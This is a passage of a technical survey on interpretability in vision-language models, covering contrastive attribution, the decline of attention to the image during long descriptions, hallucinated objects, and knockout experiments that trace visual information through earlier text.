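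They compared the pairs with the older technique of adding random noise to the image. On BLIP, an earlier vision-language model, and on LLaVA-1.5, noise pointed only to the last feed-forward layers, while the pairs also pointed to earlier and middle ones. Pairs made by repainting part of a photograph with an image generator gave results much like those from real photographs, although the generator sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers.

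Golovanevsky and colleagues were looking for parts of the network, not regions of the picture. Two photographs of different animals on different lawns are hard to use for an attribution map because their patches don't correspond. An edited copy is better suited to it. A researcher could repaint the umbrella blue, leave everything else alone and compute

```
effect = ( z_red - z_blue ) with the original image
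       - ( z_red - z_blue ) with the edited image
```

Suppose the difference is 2.8 with the original image and -2.4 with the edited copy, an effect of 5.2. To find which regions cause the effect, the researcher copies one region at a time from the edited image into the original. If copying the canopy lowers the difference to -2.3 and copying the handle lowers it only to 2.7, the canopy accounts for nearly all of the effect.

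For explaining colour words, repainting the umbrella's canopy also works better than blurring it, because blurring leaves a red smudge. But each question needs its own edit. The comparison cancels out whatever the two images share, so a pair that differs only in colour can't show why the model mentioned an umbrella.

### Objections to foils

A contrastive map depends on the foil, so there is no single correct map for "red". Lipton would expect this, since people who ask about the same event often want to know different things. Leaving out the foil doesn't avoid the problem, because readers tend to supply their own. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with the explanation that Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty, which explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. According to *Contrastive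 Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), the foil a reader assumes may not match the one the explanation involves, and naming it removes the ambiguity.

People can also abuse this dependence on the foil. Someone who wants to show that the model looked at the canopy can try foils until the map highlights only the canopy. A developer who doesn't want to draw attention to a distracting blue car can choose "green" as the foil instead of "blue", and the car's support for the wrong colour may disappear from the map.

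Fixing the rule for choosing the foil (the alternative word) before looking at any maps is the best protection against picking one for the map it produces. Using the model's second most probable word is a rule that is easy to check. It also helps to report several foils with the probability of each. A foil the model was very unlikely to write, such as "giraffe" instead of "red", shares so little evidence with the written word that the contrastive map will look much like an ordinary one.

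Omissions are harder to explain because there is no written word to start from. Suppose the photograph shows a bench behind the dog, but the description never mentions it. A researcher can take a point where the model might have mentioned the bench, such as the start of the second sentence, and compare "The dog is wet." with "A bench stands behind it." The resulting map explains why the model wrote one sentence there rather than the other. But the model could have mentioned the bench at many other points and in many other words, and each combination would produce a different map.

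## Why does attention to the image fall as a description grows?

As an assistant writes a longer description, a smaller fraction of its attention goes to the picture. Many researchers think this is why assistants tend to add objects that aren't in the picture towards the end of a description. If they are right, an attribution map for a late word may show little influence from the image.

Each layer of the language model has several attention heads. When the model predicts a word, every head gives a weight to each token so far, and each head's weights add up to one. The visual attention share is the fraction of this weight on the visual tokens. Researchers usually average it over the heads, and often over the layers.

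### How far the share falls

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 3,000 images from DOCCI, a dataset of images with very detailed captions. In layer 20, the share of attention going to visual tokens dropped sharply as the caption grew, and the share going to text rose correspondingly.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, measured the share of attention that eight models gave to the image while describing 500 COCO photographs, averaged over all layers and heads. They split each description into 20 equal parts and compared the first with the last. The share fell by between 53% (InternVL3) and 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven of the models, and by 26% in InstructBLIP, an older model that compresses the image into 32 visual tokens. They also checked each head separately in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and the share fell in 91.1%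 to 99.5% of heads.

Most of the drop seems to come near the start. Across all eight models, the image's share of attention averaged 17.9% early in the description and 13.8% in the second half, a much smaller change than the one between the first and last parts.

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, distrust raw attention weights from single layers because tokens mix information across layers. They instead used relevancy maps, which follow each token's influence through all the layers, and divided the image tokens' relevance by the relevance of all tokens. This ratio also fell as InstructBLIP's image descriptions grew longer, so the decline is not limited to raw attention weights. But the ratio is still a share, so each new text token with some relevance lowers it even if the image tokens' relevance stays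 the same.

### What the arithmetic predicts

Before a head's weights add up to one, each token has a raw weight, which is *e* to the power of its attention score. If there are `V` visual tokens with an average raw weight of `a`, and `T` text tokens with an average raw weight of `b`, then

```
visual attention share = (V × a) / (V × a + T × b)
```

The table gives the image's share of attention in LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 visual tokens, when a text token weighs as much as a visual token and when it weighs ten times as much.

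| Text tokens so far | Share with equal weights | Share with text weighted ten times as heavily |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 54% |
| 100 | 85% | 37% |
| 300 | 66% | 16% |

In each column, the raw weight on every patch stays the same from top to bottom. The image's share of attention is still lower after 300 text tokens than after 50, because the attention is divided among more text. The fall is steepest at the start, as in the measurements.

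Jung and colleagues argue that the growing number of text tokens can't be the only cause, since visual tokens far outnumber them. This argument works if all tokens have about the same weight. But if text tokens are weighted ten times as heavily as visual tokens, the image's share of attention falls by 70% as the text grows from 50 to 300 tokens, even though there are still nearly twice as many visual tokens.

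Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to this dilution. Their argument assumes that a head's query, the vector it compares with every token to get its scores, stays fixed. But the model computes a new query for each word, so the measured decline could come from both dilution and changes in the query.

Their method, IKOD, comes close to testing whether the amount of text explains the drop. At each step it copies the model's stored text and averages neighbouring tokens in the copy until about 40% of the entries remain, leaving the visual tokens unchanged. In the example above, merging 300 equally weighted text tokens into 120 would raise the image's share of attention from 16% to 32%. In the eight models, the share in the second half of the description rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, which is above the early average. The amount of text can evidently account for a drop of the size they measured.

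The calculation is too simple to predict how far a particular model's share will fall. Some of the attention goes to tokens present from the start, which reduces the decline. Description length doesn't predict the fall either. Qwen3-VL wrote the longest descriptions, averaging 324 words, but the share fell most in LLaVA-OneVision, which averaged 214.

### A theorem about token counts

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen Look Again*, state the decline as a theorem: visual attention decreases as the generated text gets longer. They start from the visual tokens' proportion of all tokens, which must fall as the answer grows. They then connect this proportion to mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the image reduces the uncertainty about the answer:

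```
I(answer; image | prompt) ≲ ( visual tokens / all tokens ) × H(answer | prompt, image)
```

Here `H` is the entropy of the answer, the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Chu and colleagues treat the mutual information as the model's attention to the image.

The formula depends on every token contributing roughly the same amount of information. In real descriptions the amounts vary widely, as the uneven log-likelihood ratios of the words show.

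Even with that assumption, the formula doesn't imply that the information falls, because the entropy on the right grows with the answer. Suppose each answer token adds one unit of entropy, and ignore the prompt. With 576 visual tokens, the limit is 0.92 × 50 = 46 units for a 50-token answer and 0.66 × 300, or about 197 units, for a 300-token answer. The mutual information between an image and an answer can never shrink as the answer gets longer, because each further token adds zero or more. The average per token falls, but only because the assumption spreads the information in proportion to the token count. The theorem restates the "equal weights" column of the table, so it provides no separate evidence that the model uses the image less.

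### Is the model forgetting the picture?

As a description grows, the model is commonly thought to use the image less and rely more on what usually appears in such scenes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described an outdoor scene that contained vehicles but no people. Late in the description, when the visual attention share had fallen to 6.2%, the model mentioned people and a handbag. Researchers call such invented details hallucinations.

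Several measurements fit this reading. In the descriptions that Yang and colleagues collected, false objects came later than true ones in the same caption, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of its length, depending on the model. Fazli and colleagues also found that InstructBLIP's false object words came later and had lower image relevance.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that false objects clustered late in the text, and that tokens whose share of attention to the image was in the lowest 30% were false markedly more often than the rest. When they raised the limit on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions from 64 to 128 tokens, the proportion of mentioned objects that were false rose from 6.4% to 13.1%.

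### What happened when researchers raised the attention

If the falling share causes the errors, restoring it should improve descriptions. Jung and colleagues compared two ways to do this with LLaVA-1.5. An earlier method, PAI, raises the attention score of every visual token in proportion to the score's size and also adjusts the output. The new method, SPARC, selects visual tokens whose attention has just risen well above its recent average and strengthens their contribution by 10% each time it selects them. The boosts accumulate, so the image's influence grows as the text gets longer.

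| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84.70 | 79.46 | 81.99 |
| PAI | 90.64 | 72.44 | 80.52 |
| SPARC | 87.72 | 79.98 | 83.67 |

Precision is the percentage of mentioned objects that are in the image, recall is the percentage of the image's annotated objects that the description mentions, and F1 combines the two. PAI removed many false objects but lowered recall by seven points. Jung and colleagues found that boosting attention to the whole image kept the attention map nearly the same from word to word, but the map has to move for a description to cover the whole scene. Selective boosting avoided the loss but raised recall by only half a point.

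Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, obtained a starker contrast. They gave models a photograph with a caption that contradicted it, such as a zebra facing the photographer in one and facing away in the other. The model had to state the spatial relation in the photograph and then the one in the caption. They multiplied the attention to the image throughout the reply, or else boosted the image only at the word for the photograph's relation and the text only at the word for the caption's relation. These are the percentages of replies that gave the photograph's relation correctly:

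| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Boost at the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 24.3 | 15.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 31.3 | 31.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7 | 29.0 | 59.3 |

For two of the three models, increasing attention to the image made answers about the image worse. The boosts were large, around 11 to 13 times, and a constant boost that strong may disrupt the reply. The result still suggests that what matters is whether the model attends to the image at the words that depend on it.

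Chu and colleagues found that prompting a model with words alone to look at the image again did not raise its visual attention. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL to pause and reflect on its answer, and inserted a second copy of the visual tokens at each pause. In the model's final conclusions, 8.7% of the objects mentioned were false when it reflected without the copy, 8.4% when it received the copy but wrote no reflection, and 3.7% with both. Doubling the number of visual tokens did little by itself.

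Yang and colleagues had more success by compressing the text. Their method, IKOD, combines the predictions from the full text and the merged text. Across the eight models, it reduced the proportion of false objects from 10.1% to 8.0%, while recall fell by one point. When a model had begun to name a false object, merging alone cut that word's probability by about two thirds.

This is the best evidence that the accumulated text contributes to false objects, but it doesn't show that too little attention to the image is the reason. Averaging the text also blurs the words that made the false object a likely guess. If a model writes "people" because it has just written about parked cars and a street, blurring "cars" and "street" would weaken that guess even if the image's influence stayed the same.

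### Late words differ in other ways

The share of attention on the image falls for true and false words alike, so any group of words that tends to come later will have a lower share. A fair comparison would match true and false objects at the same point in the text. The comparisons above don't, and the gap they show is small. Yang and colleagues report that, within the same caption, image attention was 0.1% to 9.7% lower for false objects, depending on the model, compared with an overall decline of more than half in most models.

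Averaged over all captions, the image received 20.0% of the models' attention for true object words and 17.8% for false ones. The 17.8% is about the same as the average for all words early in the description and well above the 13.8% average for the second half. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models name absent objects because they have forgotten the image.

A description usually begins with the main subject and moves on to the background. In one caption that Jung and colleagues print, LLaVA-1.5 starts with two cats on a bed and ends with laptops and a remote control. Small or half-hidden objects are easier to mistake wherever the description mentions them, so late errors would be common even if the model attended to the image equally throughout.

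This may also explain why the effect of length seems to level off. The proportion of false objects doubled when LLaVA-1.5's limit rose from 64 to 128 tokens, but it stayed at 13.1% when Li, Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 256. Across the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens lengthened the average description from 92 to 153 words, but the proportion of false objects rose only from 9.8% to 10.1%. The image's share of attention also levels off, so these figures don't rule out an effect of attention.

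Fazli and colleagues found that the model mostly gave high probabilities to words for objects in the image and low probabilities to words for objects that weren't there. A blurry shape in the background could make the model uncertain and also lead it to a wrong word, regardless of how much attention it paid to the image. Their method boosts the image's influence only when the probability of the model's top prediction falls below a set threshold.

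Comparing true and false objects matched on position, size and the model's confidence would show how much of the association between attention and false objects remains. Another test would lengthen the text without changing what is described, for example by placing an irrelevant paragraph between the picture and the description. If dilution causes false objects, they should then appear earlier in the description.

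### A share is not a measure of dependence

Suppose the visual attention share is 54% when the model writes the opening "A" of a description and 16% when it writes "red" much later. Without the picture, the model would probably still begin with "A" but might well choose another colour. "Red" therefore depends more on the image, despite its lower attention share. A log-likelihood ratio would show this dependence, which the attention share can't measure.

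Averaging across heads also hides the ones that matter. If one head in a hundred puts 90% of its attention on the umbrella's canopy, it adds less than one percentage point to the average share, but it may determine the colour the model names.

A high attention weight doesn't mean that a token is useful. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Gupta and colleagues found that about 30% of the attention went to the first token of the input, a formatting marker. Blocking all attention to it didn't reduce the model's accuracy. Visual tokens can also receive a lot of attention without being useful. When Fazli and colleagues gave InstructBLIP a plain black image, fewer than 10% of the image tokens received more than half of the relevance.

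Gupta and colleagues also asked models to name the fruit in a photograph and solve an unrelated mathematics puzzle. The image's share peaked at the fruit's name, and when they reversed the order of the tasks, the peak moved to the end of the reply. Blocking LLaVA-OneVision 7B's access to the image while it wrote "The fruit in the image is" did not lower its accuracy, but blocking access at the fruit's name reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 15.0%. The replies were short and had a fixed format, so they can't show how large such a peak would be after 300 words of description. They show that a low share at most words can be harmless.

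The attention that leaves the image may also go to words that already carry information from it. When the model writes "dog" a second time, it can attend to the first mention, whose hidden state reflects the animal in the photograph. The visual attention share counts this as attention to text. Knockout experiments, which block attention to chosen tokens, can test what the image and the earlier words each contribute.

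## How much do later words take from the image through earlier text?

When a model writes "A brown dog sits beside a red umbrella. The dog is wet," part of the photograph's influence on the second "dog" can pass through the first. Earlier text carries visual content partly in its words, so a reader of "a red umbrella" knows the umbrella's colour without seeing the photograph. The hidden states of the earlier tokens can carry more. For every token it has processed, the model stores a key vector and a value vector at each layer. Later tokens compare their queries with the keys to set the attention weights, and the values hold the content that attention passes on. The model computed the vectors for "dog" while it could attend to the visual tokens, so they may record that the animal is a spaniel, even though the word doesn't. The user's prompt usually comes after the image, so the vectors for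 its tokens can hold visual content too.

Pasting the finished description into a new conversation, without the photograph, would separate the two by keeping the words but not the stored vectors. The model could still report that the umbrella is red, but it could only guess the breed.

### Three effects of the image on a word

A researcher can cut the image off from a word in three ways, and each measures something different.

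- The direct effect is what a token loses when the researcher blocks only its own attention to the visual tokens. "Its own" means the attention of the position that predicts it, which for the second "dog" is "The".
- The fixed-text effect is what a token loses when the researcher changes the image and keeps the earlier words, whose hidden states the model then recomputes.
- The total effect is what changes when the researcher changes the image and the model writes the whole answer again.

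```
direct_t     = log p(y_t | normal run)
             - log p(y_t | attention from position t-1 to the visual tokens blocked)
```

When the changed image is a blurred copy, the fixed-text effect is the log-likelihood ratio. The total effect has no formula for a single token, because the rewritten answer may not contain that token. A researcher has to compare the answers, for example by counting how often each version mentions a dog.

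In the earlier table of ratios, blurring the photograph cut the probability of the first "dog" from 0.85 to 0.05, but that of the second only from 0.95 to 0.93, a fixed-text effect of 0.02. If we ignore the other words, the probability that the model writes both is 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.81, when the photograph is clear and 0.05 × 0.93, or 0.05, when it is blurred. The photograph therefore strongly affects whether the second "dog" appears, almost entirely by affecting whether the first one does.

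The word "wet" could behave quite differently. These numbers are also invented:

| Token | Normal run | Its own attention to the image blocked | Image blurred, same words | Direct effect | Fixed-text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| second "dog" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| "wet" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 2.48 |

The umbrella hints at rain, but the earlier words alone do not make "wet" likely. Blocking attention to the image when the model predicts "wet" has little effect on the word's probability. Most of the image's contribution to "wet" must therefore have come through the stored vectors of earlier tokens, perhaps those the model computed at "dog" while attending to the fur.

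The gap between the two effects is only a rough guide to what the hidden states carry. When one route is blocked, another may compensate, so the direct effect can be small even for a route the model normally uses.

Most of the attribution methods described so far measure the fixed-text effect. Xing and colleagues change the image and score the original words, and EAGLE does the same when it explains a caption. Chen and colleagues came closer to the total effect when they removed image regions and checked whether the model's new answer was correct.

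### Descriptions written without direct access to the image

Attention knockout blocks attention from chosen positions to chosen tokens and keeps the states the model has already computed. Adding minus infinity to the relevant attention scores before the softmax makes the corresponding weights exactly zero. The remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1. If a head had 16% of its weight on the visual tokens, blocking them raises each of its other weights by about 19%.

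The simplest version blocks the whole answer's direct access to the image. This removes more than the image's direct effect on one word, because later words also draw on the hidden states of earlier answer tokens, which were computed without direct access to the image.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, did this with actual descriptions. They asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 COCO photographs, then repeated the request with different knockouts. They used a second language model to list the objects in the original and new descriptions, and scored the match with F1.

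When the answer tokens could not attend to the image at any layer but the prompt tokens could, the model still wrote fluent descriptions, and the average F1 was 0.4. Because the judge was not perfectly consistent, even knockouts that began after layer 40, which hardly changed the descriptions, scored only about 0.8. So the model kept very roughly half of what it could have kept. For one photograph, it still reported a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste. For another, it described a marine's white cap as black and left out the smartphone.

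F1 was zero when the prompt tokens could not attend to the image, even though the answer tokens could. The model generated an apology and a statement that it was unable to describe images. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens hold a compressed description of the whole image, and that the model cannot answer without it.

The zero is weaker evidence for this than the 0.4. The answer tokens had full access to the picture throughout, but the model never described it. The prompt's hidden states may also determine whether the model treats the request as one that comes with a picture, and once the answer had begun with "I'm sorry", those words may have led the model to continue in the same way.

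Kaduri and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to separating words from hidden states. They used MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, where guessing gets about half right. In one condition the model answered from the stored states of the earlier request to describe the image, with no visual tokens. In another, GPT-4 answered from the written description alone. These are the percentages of correct answers:

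| Source of the answer | Celebrity | Colour | Existence of an object | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.2 | 86.7 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Stored states of the prompt | 70.0 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| Stored states of the prompt and 5% of the visual tokens | 79.4 | 80.0 | 91.7 | 81.5 |
| Written description, read by GPT-4 | 35.9 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 73.2 |

The prompt's states helped to identify celebrities, whom a description often leaves unnamed, but they were useless for colours, where the written description did as well as the image. GPT-4's 35.9% is below chance, so it probably declined to answer some of the celebrity questions, which exaggerates the gap. Still, the 70.0% from the prompt's states is well above chance. Evidently, the words and these particular hidden states can each hold content that the other lacks.

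### What "information migration" does and doesn't show

At about the same time, *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general account called information migration. Text tokens can attend to visual tokens but not the other way round, so the text tokens absorb visual content layer by layer until the model no longer needs the visual tokens.

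Their evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 7B on the MME benchmark. The model scored 1866 normally and 971 without the image. When they deleted all the visual tokens from the last 16 of its 32 layers, it scored 1872. With a blank white image in the first 16 layers and nothing after that, it scored 845, worse than with no image, because the white image had misled the model and deleting it halfway didn't correct this.

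The experiment tests depth in the network, though, not position in the answer. Every new token passes through all the layers in order, so it can still attend to the image in layers 1 to 16. The result shows that a token finishes taking information from the image by the middle of the network, but not that later words can get that information from earlier words instead of attending to the image themselves. MME's answers are also so short that they have almost no earlier words. Lin and colleagues compared descriptions only in a few sample conversations, where the answers looked much the same with and without the deletion.

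Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked which text tokens receive the visual content. They had ten models name the main object of a photograph in one word. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, they found the attention heads that mattered most for the answer, then blocked those heads from passing image information to one text token at a time.

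The image's contribution went to the label that marks the start of the assistant's reply and to the colon after it, with almost none going to the words of the question. When Kim and colleagues left open only the routes to three of the label's five pieces, including the colon, the model kept 97.7% of the answer's logit. They infer that these tokens first take in the meaning of the question and then the part of the image relevant to it.

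This may not conflict with the idea that the prompt holds a description of the picture. The prompt in Kaduri and colleagues' test was 60 tokens long, far more than "describe the image" needs, so it presumably included the standard text that surrounds a request. Visual content stored on the tokens of that standard text would look like content stored in the prompt as a whole.

Kim and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a head's importance for the answer and the weight it put on the image. A falling share of attention on the image is therefore a poor guide to how much visual content the text already contains. A one-word answer, however, has no earlier answer words that could carry visual content.

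### Counting shapes with the view cut off

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, studied what happens during longer answers. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and their main task was counting coloured shapes in generated pictures. Because they had made the pictures, they knew exactly which facts each question required. They measured what they call the knockout loss:

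```
knockout loss = accuracy with normal access to the image
              - accuracy with the answer's attention to the image blocked
```

The block could start with the first answer token or at any later one, and the model kept everything it had already computed.

The first experiment compared two kinds of answer to the same questions. When the model gave only the final answer, blocking the answer's access to the image did not lower accuracy. Blocking the question's access did, if the block began before about layer 44 of 64. The model seems to have computed these answers while processing the question.

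When the model reasoned step by step in up to 120 words, the same block on the answer lowered performance by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on how the model was run. Starting the block after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss seen when it started after the first token, and by 64 tokens the loss was small. The loss vanished when the model was given the same instruction to reason but was forced to answer at once, so the instruction itself did not cause it.

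The contrast also appeared on TallyQA, a set of questions about counting objects in real photographs. There, reasoning didn't make the model more accurate even with normal access, and with the block the model did worse when it reasoned than when it simply answered. This is probably because the model describes the picture as it reasons, and when it can't see the picture, it makes errors in the description and then relies on them.

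#### Supplying the facts as text

If earlier text can replace the image, it should do so only when it contains the facts needed to answer the question. Osaka and colleagues tested this by adding one of three texts to the question. The complete description listed every object's colour, shape and location but didn't give the count. The partial description was the same list without the colours, and the third text was the same length but about something unrelated.

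With the complete description, blocking the image at any point in the answer had no effect on overall accuracy. With the partial description or the unrelated text, blocking it after up to 64 tokens reduced accuracy at least as much as with no description. So the complete description prevented the loss because of its content, not because it added length.

In a two-question version, Osaka and colleagues fixed the model's reply to the first question. The first question might ask which quarter of the picture contains the only red triangle, and the second how many blue objects that quarter contains. When the reply was "Lower right", which is correct but doesn't help answer the second question, blocking the image lowered accuracy. A longer reply that also listed the colours and shapes in that quarter almost eliminated this loss, but a reply of equal length that listed only the shapes did not.

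On photographs, they asked for the colour of an object identified by its relation to another, such as the rope a skier is holding. A complete description again removed the loss, but here it contained the answer. Without a description, the loss was small unless they also blocked the question from attending to the image. InternVL3-14B behaved like the main model on single counting questions and with the different replies, but the effect of added descriptions was much less clear in its two-question results.

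#### The same words with a different history

These tests change the words, so they can't show what the hidden states contribute. Osaka and colleagues therefore took the first 64 tokens of an answer and had the model process the same tokens twice, once with the second question able to attend to the image and once without. The tokens came either from runs in which the question could attend to the image or from runs in which it could not. From token 65 on, they either left the answer's access to the image alone or blocked it. The table gives accuracy on 100 pictures in per cent.

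| Source of the 64 tokens | Question can attend to the image in the replay | Normal access after token 64 | Blocked after token 64 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with access | Yes | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| Runs with access | No | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Runs without access | Yes | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| Runs without access | No | 69 | 33 | 36 |

For both sources, the loss was larger when the question had no access to the image, by 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15) and 20 points (9 to 31). The visible text was identical within each pair, so the difference must come from the hidden states the model computed for the question and the first 64 tokens. A study of only the written text would miss this difference.

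The 33% in the last row is what a model would score by always giving the same answer, since the correct count was 0, 1 or 2 about equally often. Of the 67 wrong answers in that cell, 43 claimed that the object from the first question was the only one there. The 36-point loss therefore reflects this particular error as much as the amount of missing information. The model also wrote the rest of each answer freely, so the experiment can't identify which stored vectors caused the difference, and Osaka and colleagues have not established the result for InternVL3.

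#### Before and after the model writes the facts

In the last experiment, the model supplied the facts itself. Osaka and colleagues blocked the image partway through each answer, starting either just before the model wrote the first colour it needed or at the first token after the text contained enough information to determine the count.

Blocking access to the image before the first colour lowered accuracy by 16.7 points (16 fewer correct answers out of 96). Blocking it after the facts were in the text did not change accuracy across 85 answers. When the question had no access to the image either, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points. The pattern held when only pictures for which the answer reached both blocking points were compared.

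A knockout might lower accuracy just by disturbing the model, so they also ran a swap. They recoloured some shapes so that the correct count changed, say from 1 to 2, and replaced the visual tokens' stored keys and values with those from the edited picture, leaving the text's stored vectors unchanged. The swap made the model give the edited picture's count more often if it was done before the model had written the colours, but not after. Swapping in vectors from a picture with a shape recoloured in another quarter changed accuracy by only 1.2 points (interval -2.3 to 4.6), so replacing the stored vectors did little harm by itself.

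The swap gives clearer evidence on hidden states. When the colours were not yet in the text, the model followed the new picture even though the states of the question and earlier answer tokens all came from the original. The information stored in those states was not enough to determine the answer.

The later point comes after the model has written the colours, but it is also several steps further into the answer, when the model may already have settled on a count. Osaka and colleagues therefore don't claim that writing the colours made the image unnecessary. They found the two points with a rule that used the true colours, and nobody checked the rule independently. The before-and-after results cover one model on one synthetic task.

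A knockout loss of zero means that blocking this route at this point didn't change overall accuracy. Some answers may have become wrong while others became right, and other routes may have made up for the blocked one. Even if none of the 85 answers had changed, the true rate of change could still be about 4%. A zero measured after the colours are in the text also doesn't show that the image was unused, because the model used it to write the colours.

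### Longer reasoning

In the counting task, a period of dependence on the image was followed by a period without it. Others have found a similar pattern in longer chains of reasoning. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested eight models on four sets of visual reasoning problems. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, as it does in descriptions.

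They then deleted all the visual tokens partway through the answer, which has the same effect on later tokens as a knockout in every layer. For Qwen3-VL 8B, accuracy in per cent was:

| Problem set | Image kept | Deleted at token 50 | At token 100 | At token 200 | At token 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
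| MMStar | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Sammani and Deligiannis regard token 200 as the best point to drop the image. On the logic problems, dropping it hurt the larger Qwen3-VL 32B more. Its score fell from 51.6% to 27.9% when the image was dropped at token 50, and was still four points lower when it was dropped at token 300.

The figures on the right of the table are flat partly because some answers were short. A deletion at token 200 does nothing to an answer that ends at token 150. On HallusionBench, the average share of the prompt removed from Qwen3-VL 8B was 53.5% with a deletion at token 50 but only 1.3% at token 200. Sammani and Deligiannis count the removal as zero both for answers that ended too early and for those that grew longer than the original, so a low share doesn't always mean a short answer. But in most cases,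 the answer had probably ended before the late deletion.

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut a chain of reasoning off midway and had the model finish it without the image. According to Osaka and colleagues, this reduced accuracy only slightly. If the model also reread the first half without the image, its hidden states could hold only the visual information that the words conveyed, and the words alone were nearly enough to maintain accuracy.

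Sun and colleagues treat this as a fault to correct, which they call visual forgetting. *Remember-R1* (2026) likewise trains models to keep relying on the image as their reasoning gets longer. The counting results suggest that forgetting may be harmless in some cases. A model that has already written down the two colours it needs loses nothing by ignoring the picture. Forgetting is a problem when the text lacks a needed fact or contains a false one, and an overall fall in dependence on the image doesn't show whether the forgetting is harmful.

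### Why descriptions may be different

To answer a counting question, a model needs a fixed set of facts, and once they are in the text it can finish without the picture. A description has no such point, because each new object is a fact that the earlier text doesn't contain. After writing "A brown dog sits beside a red umbrella", for example, the model still needs the image to add the bench behind them.

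Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, provide some evidence that captions need more from the image than single-token answers do. They deleted all the visual tokens after a chosen layer in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. Single-token answers held up fairly well when they deleted the tokens after an early layer. Captions of the same images changed sharply, and came close to the originals only when the visual tokens stayed until late in the network.

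They found the same order inside a single reply. Two models wrote a summary of the problem, a caption, some reasoning and then a conclusion. Early cuts changed the caption most, the reasoning less and the summary least. With severe cuts, the models were also more accurate when they answered in a single token than when they wrote out all these parts first.

"Early" again refers to layers, not words, so each new token could still attend to the image in the layers below the cut. Caption scores are also hard to compare with scores for one-letter answers, because Ghosh and colleagues judged captions by their similarity to the original wording or meaning, and a long text can differ from its original in many more ways than a single letter can. After they trained the cut models to imitate the original models, captions recovered at most depths, but free-form answers about charts recovered much less.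 Ghosh and colleagues interpret the sensitivity of captions as a sign that the model returns to the image at many steps. Their results fit this interpretation but don't test it, because they never blocked the image at only some words.

The knockouts by Kaduri and colleagues are more direct evidence. They acted on every answer token of real descriptions and mainly removed detail. The cat and the sink survived because the prompt's states already held them, so the image may have only a small direct effect on even the first mention of a large object. Kaduri and colleagues also checked where the answer tokens attended when naming objects that the knockout had removed. In the middle layers, attention peaked on the object or within one visual token of it for almost 73% of 231 such objects. This suggests that the model reads small things from the image when it names them, as Gupta and colleagues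 found for the name of the fruit.

If so, a word's direct effect should depend less on its position in the description than on whether the earlier text or the stored states already supply it. The model would need to use the image again to name a toothpaste tube in the last sentence, but not to mention the cat for the fifth time. None of these experiments measured this word by word in a long description. A researcher could do so by separating first mentions of objects from repeats in a set of descriptions, then computing the direct and fixed-text effects of each object word. They would need to average the results for large and small objects separately, since descriptions tend to name large objects first.

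The image can also contribute to false words through earlier text. In the example from Yang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a scene with vehicles and then added people who weren't there. Suppose that once the text has mentioned parked cars, "people" is just as likely with a blurred image as with the real one. The word's fixed-text effect is then zero, and a map of it would be blank. But if the model wrote "cars" because of the photograph, it might have mentioned neither cars nor people given a different one. The photograph would then have contributed to the mistake, even though no region of it looks like a person.

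## Can attribution be traced back through earlier words to the image?

In the description "A brown dog sits beside a red umbrella. The dog is wet," blurring the photograph hardly changes the probability of the second "dog". A map of this change is almost blank, although the description mentions a dog only because there is one in the picture. To show this dependence on the image, a method has to trace the second "dog" back to the first, and the first back to the image.

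### Two simple remedies

The easiest remedy is to explain the first mention instead of the later one, which is sensible when the later one is a plain repeat. In the earlier invented example, the log-likelihood ratio was 2.83 for the first "dog" and 0.02 for the second, so there is far more to explain for the first.

Tracing attribution back through earlier words works less well when the later text adds something. If a description mentions a "dog" and later calls it "wet", the word "wet" has no earlier mention. A map for the first "dog" would cover the animal in general, while the evidence for "wet" is presumably in the fur. If the later sentence uses "it" or "the animal", someone has to decide which earlier word that refers to. A false word, such as "people" after "cars", may also have no earlier mention.

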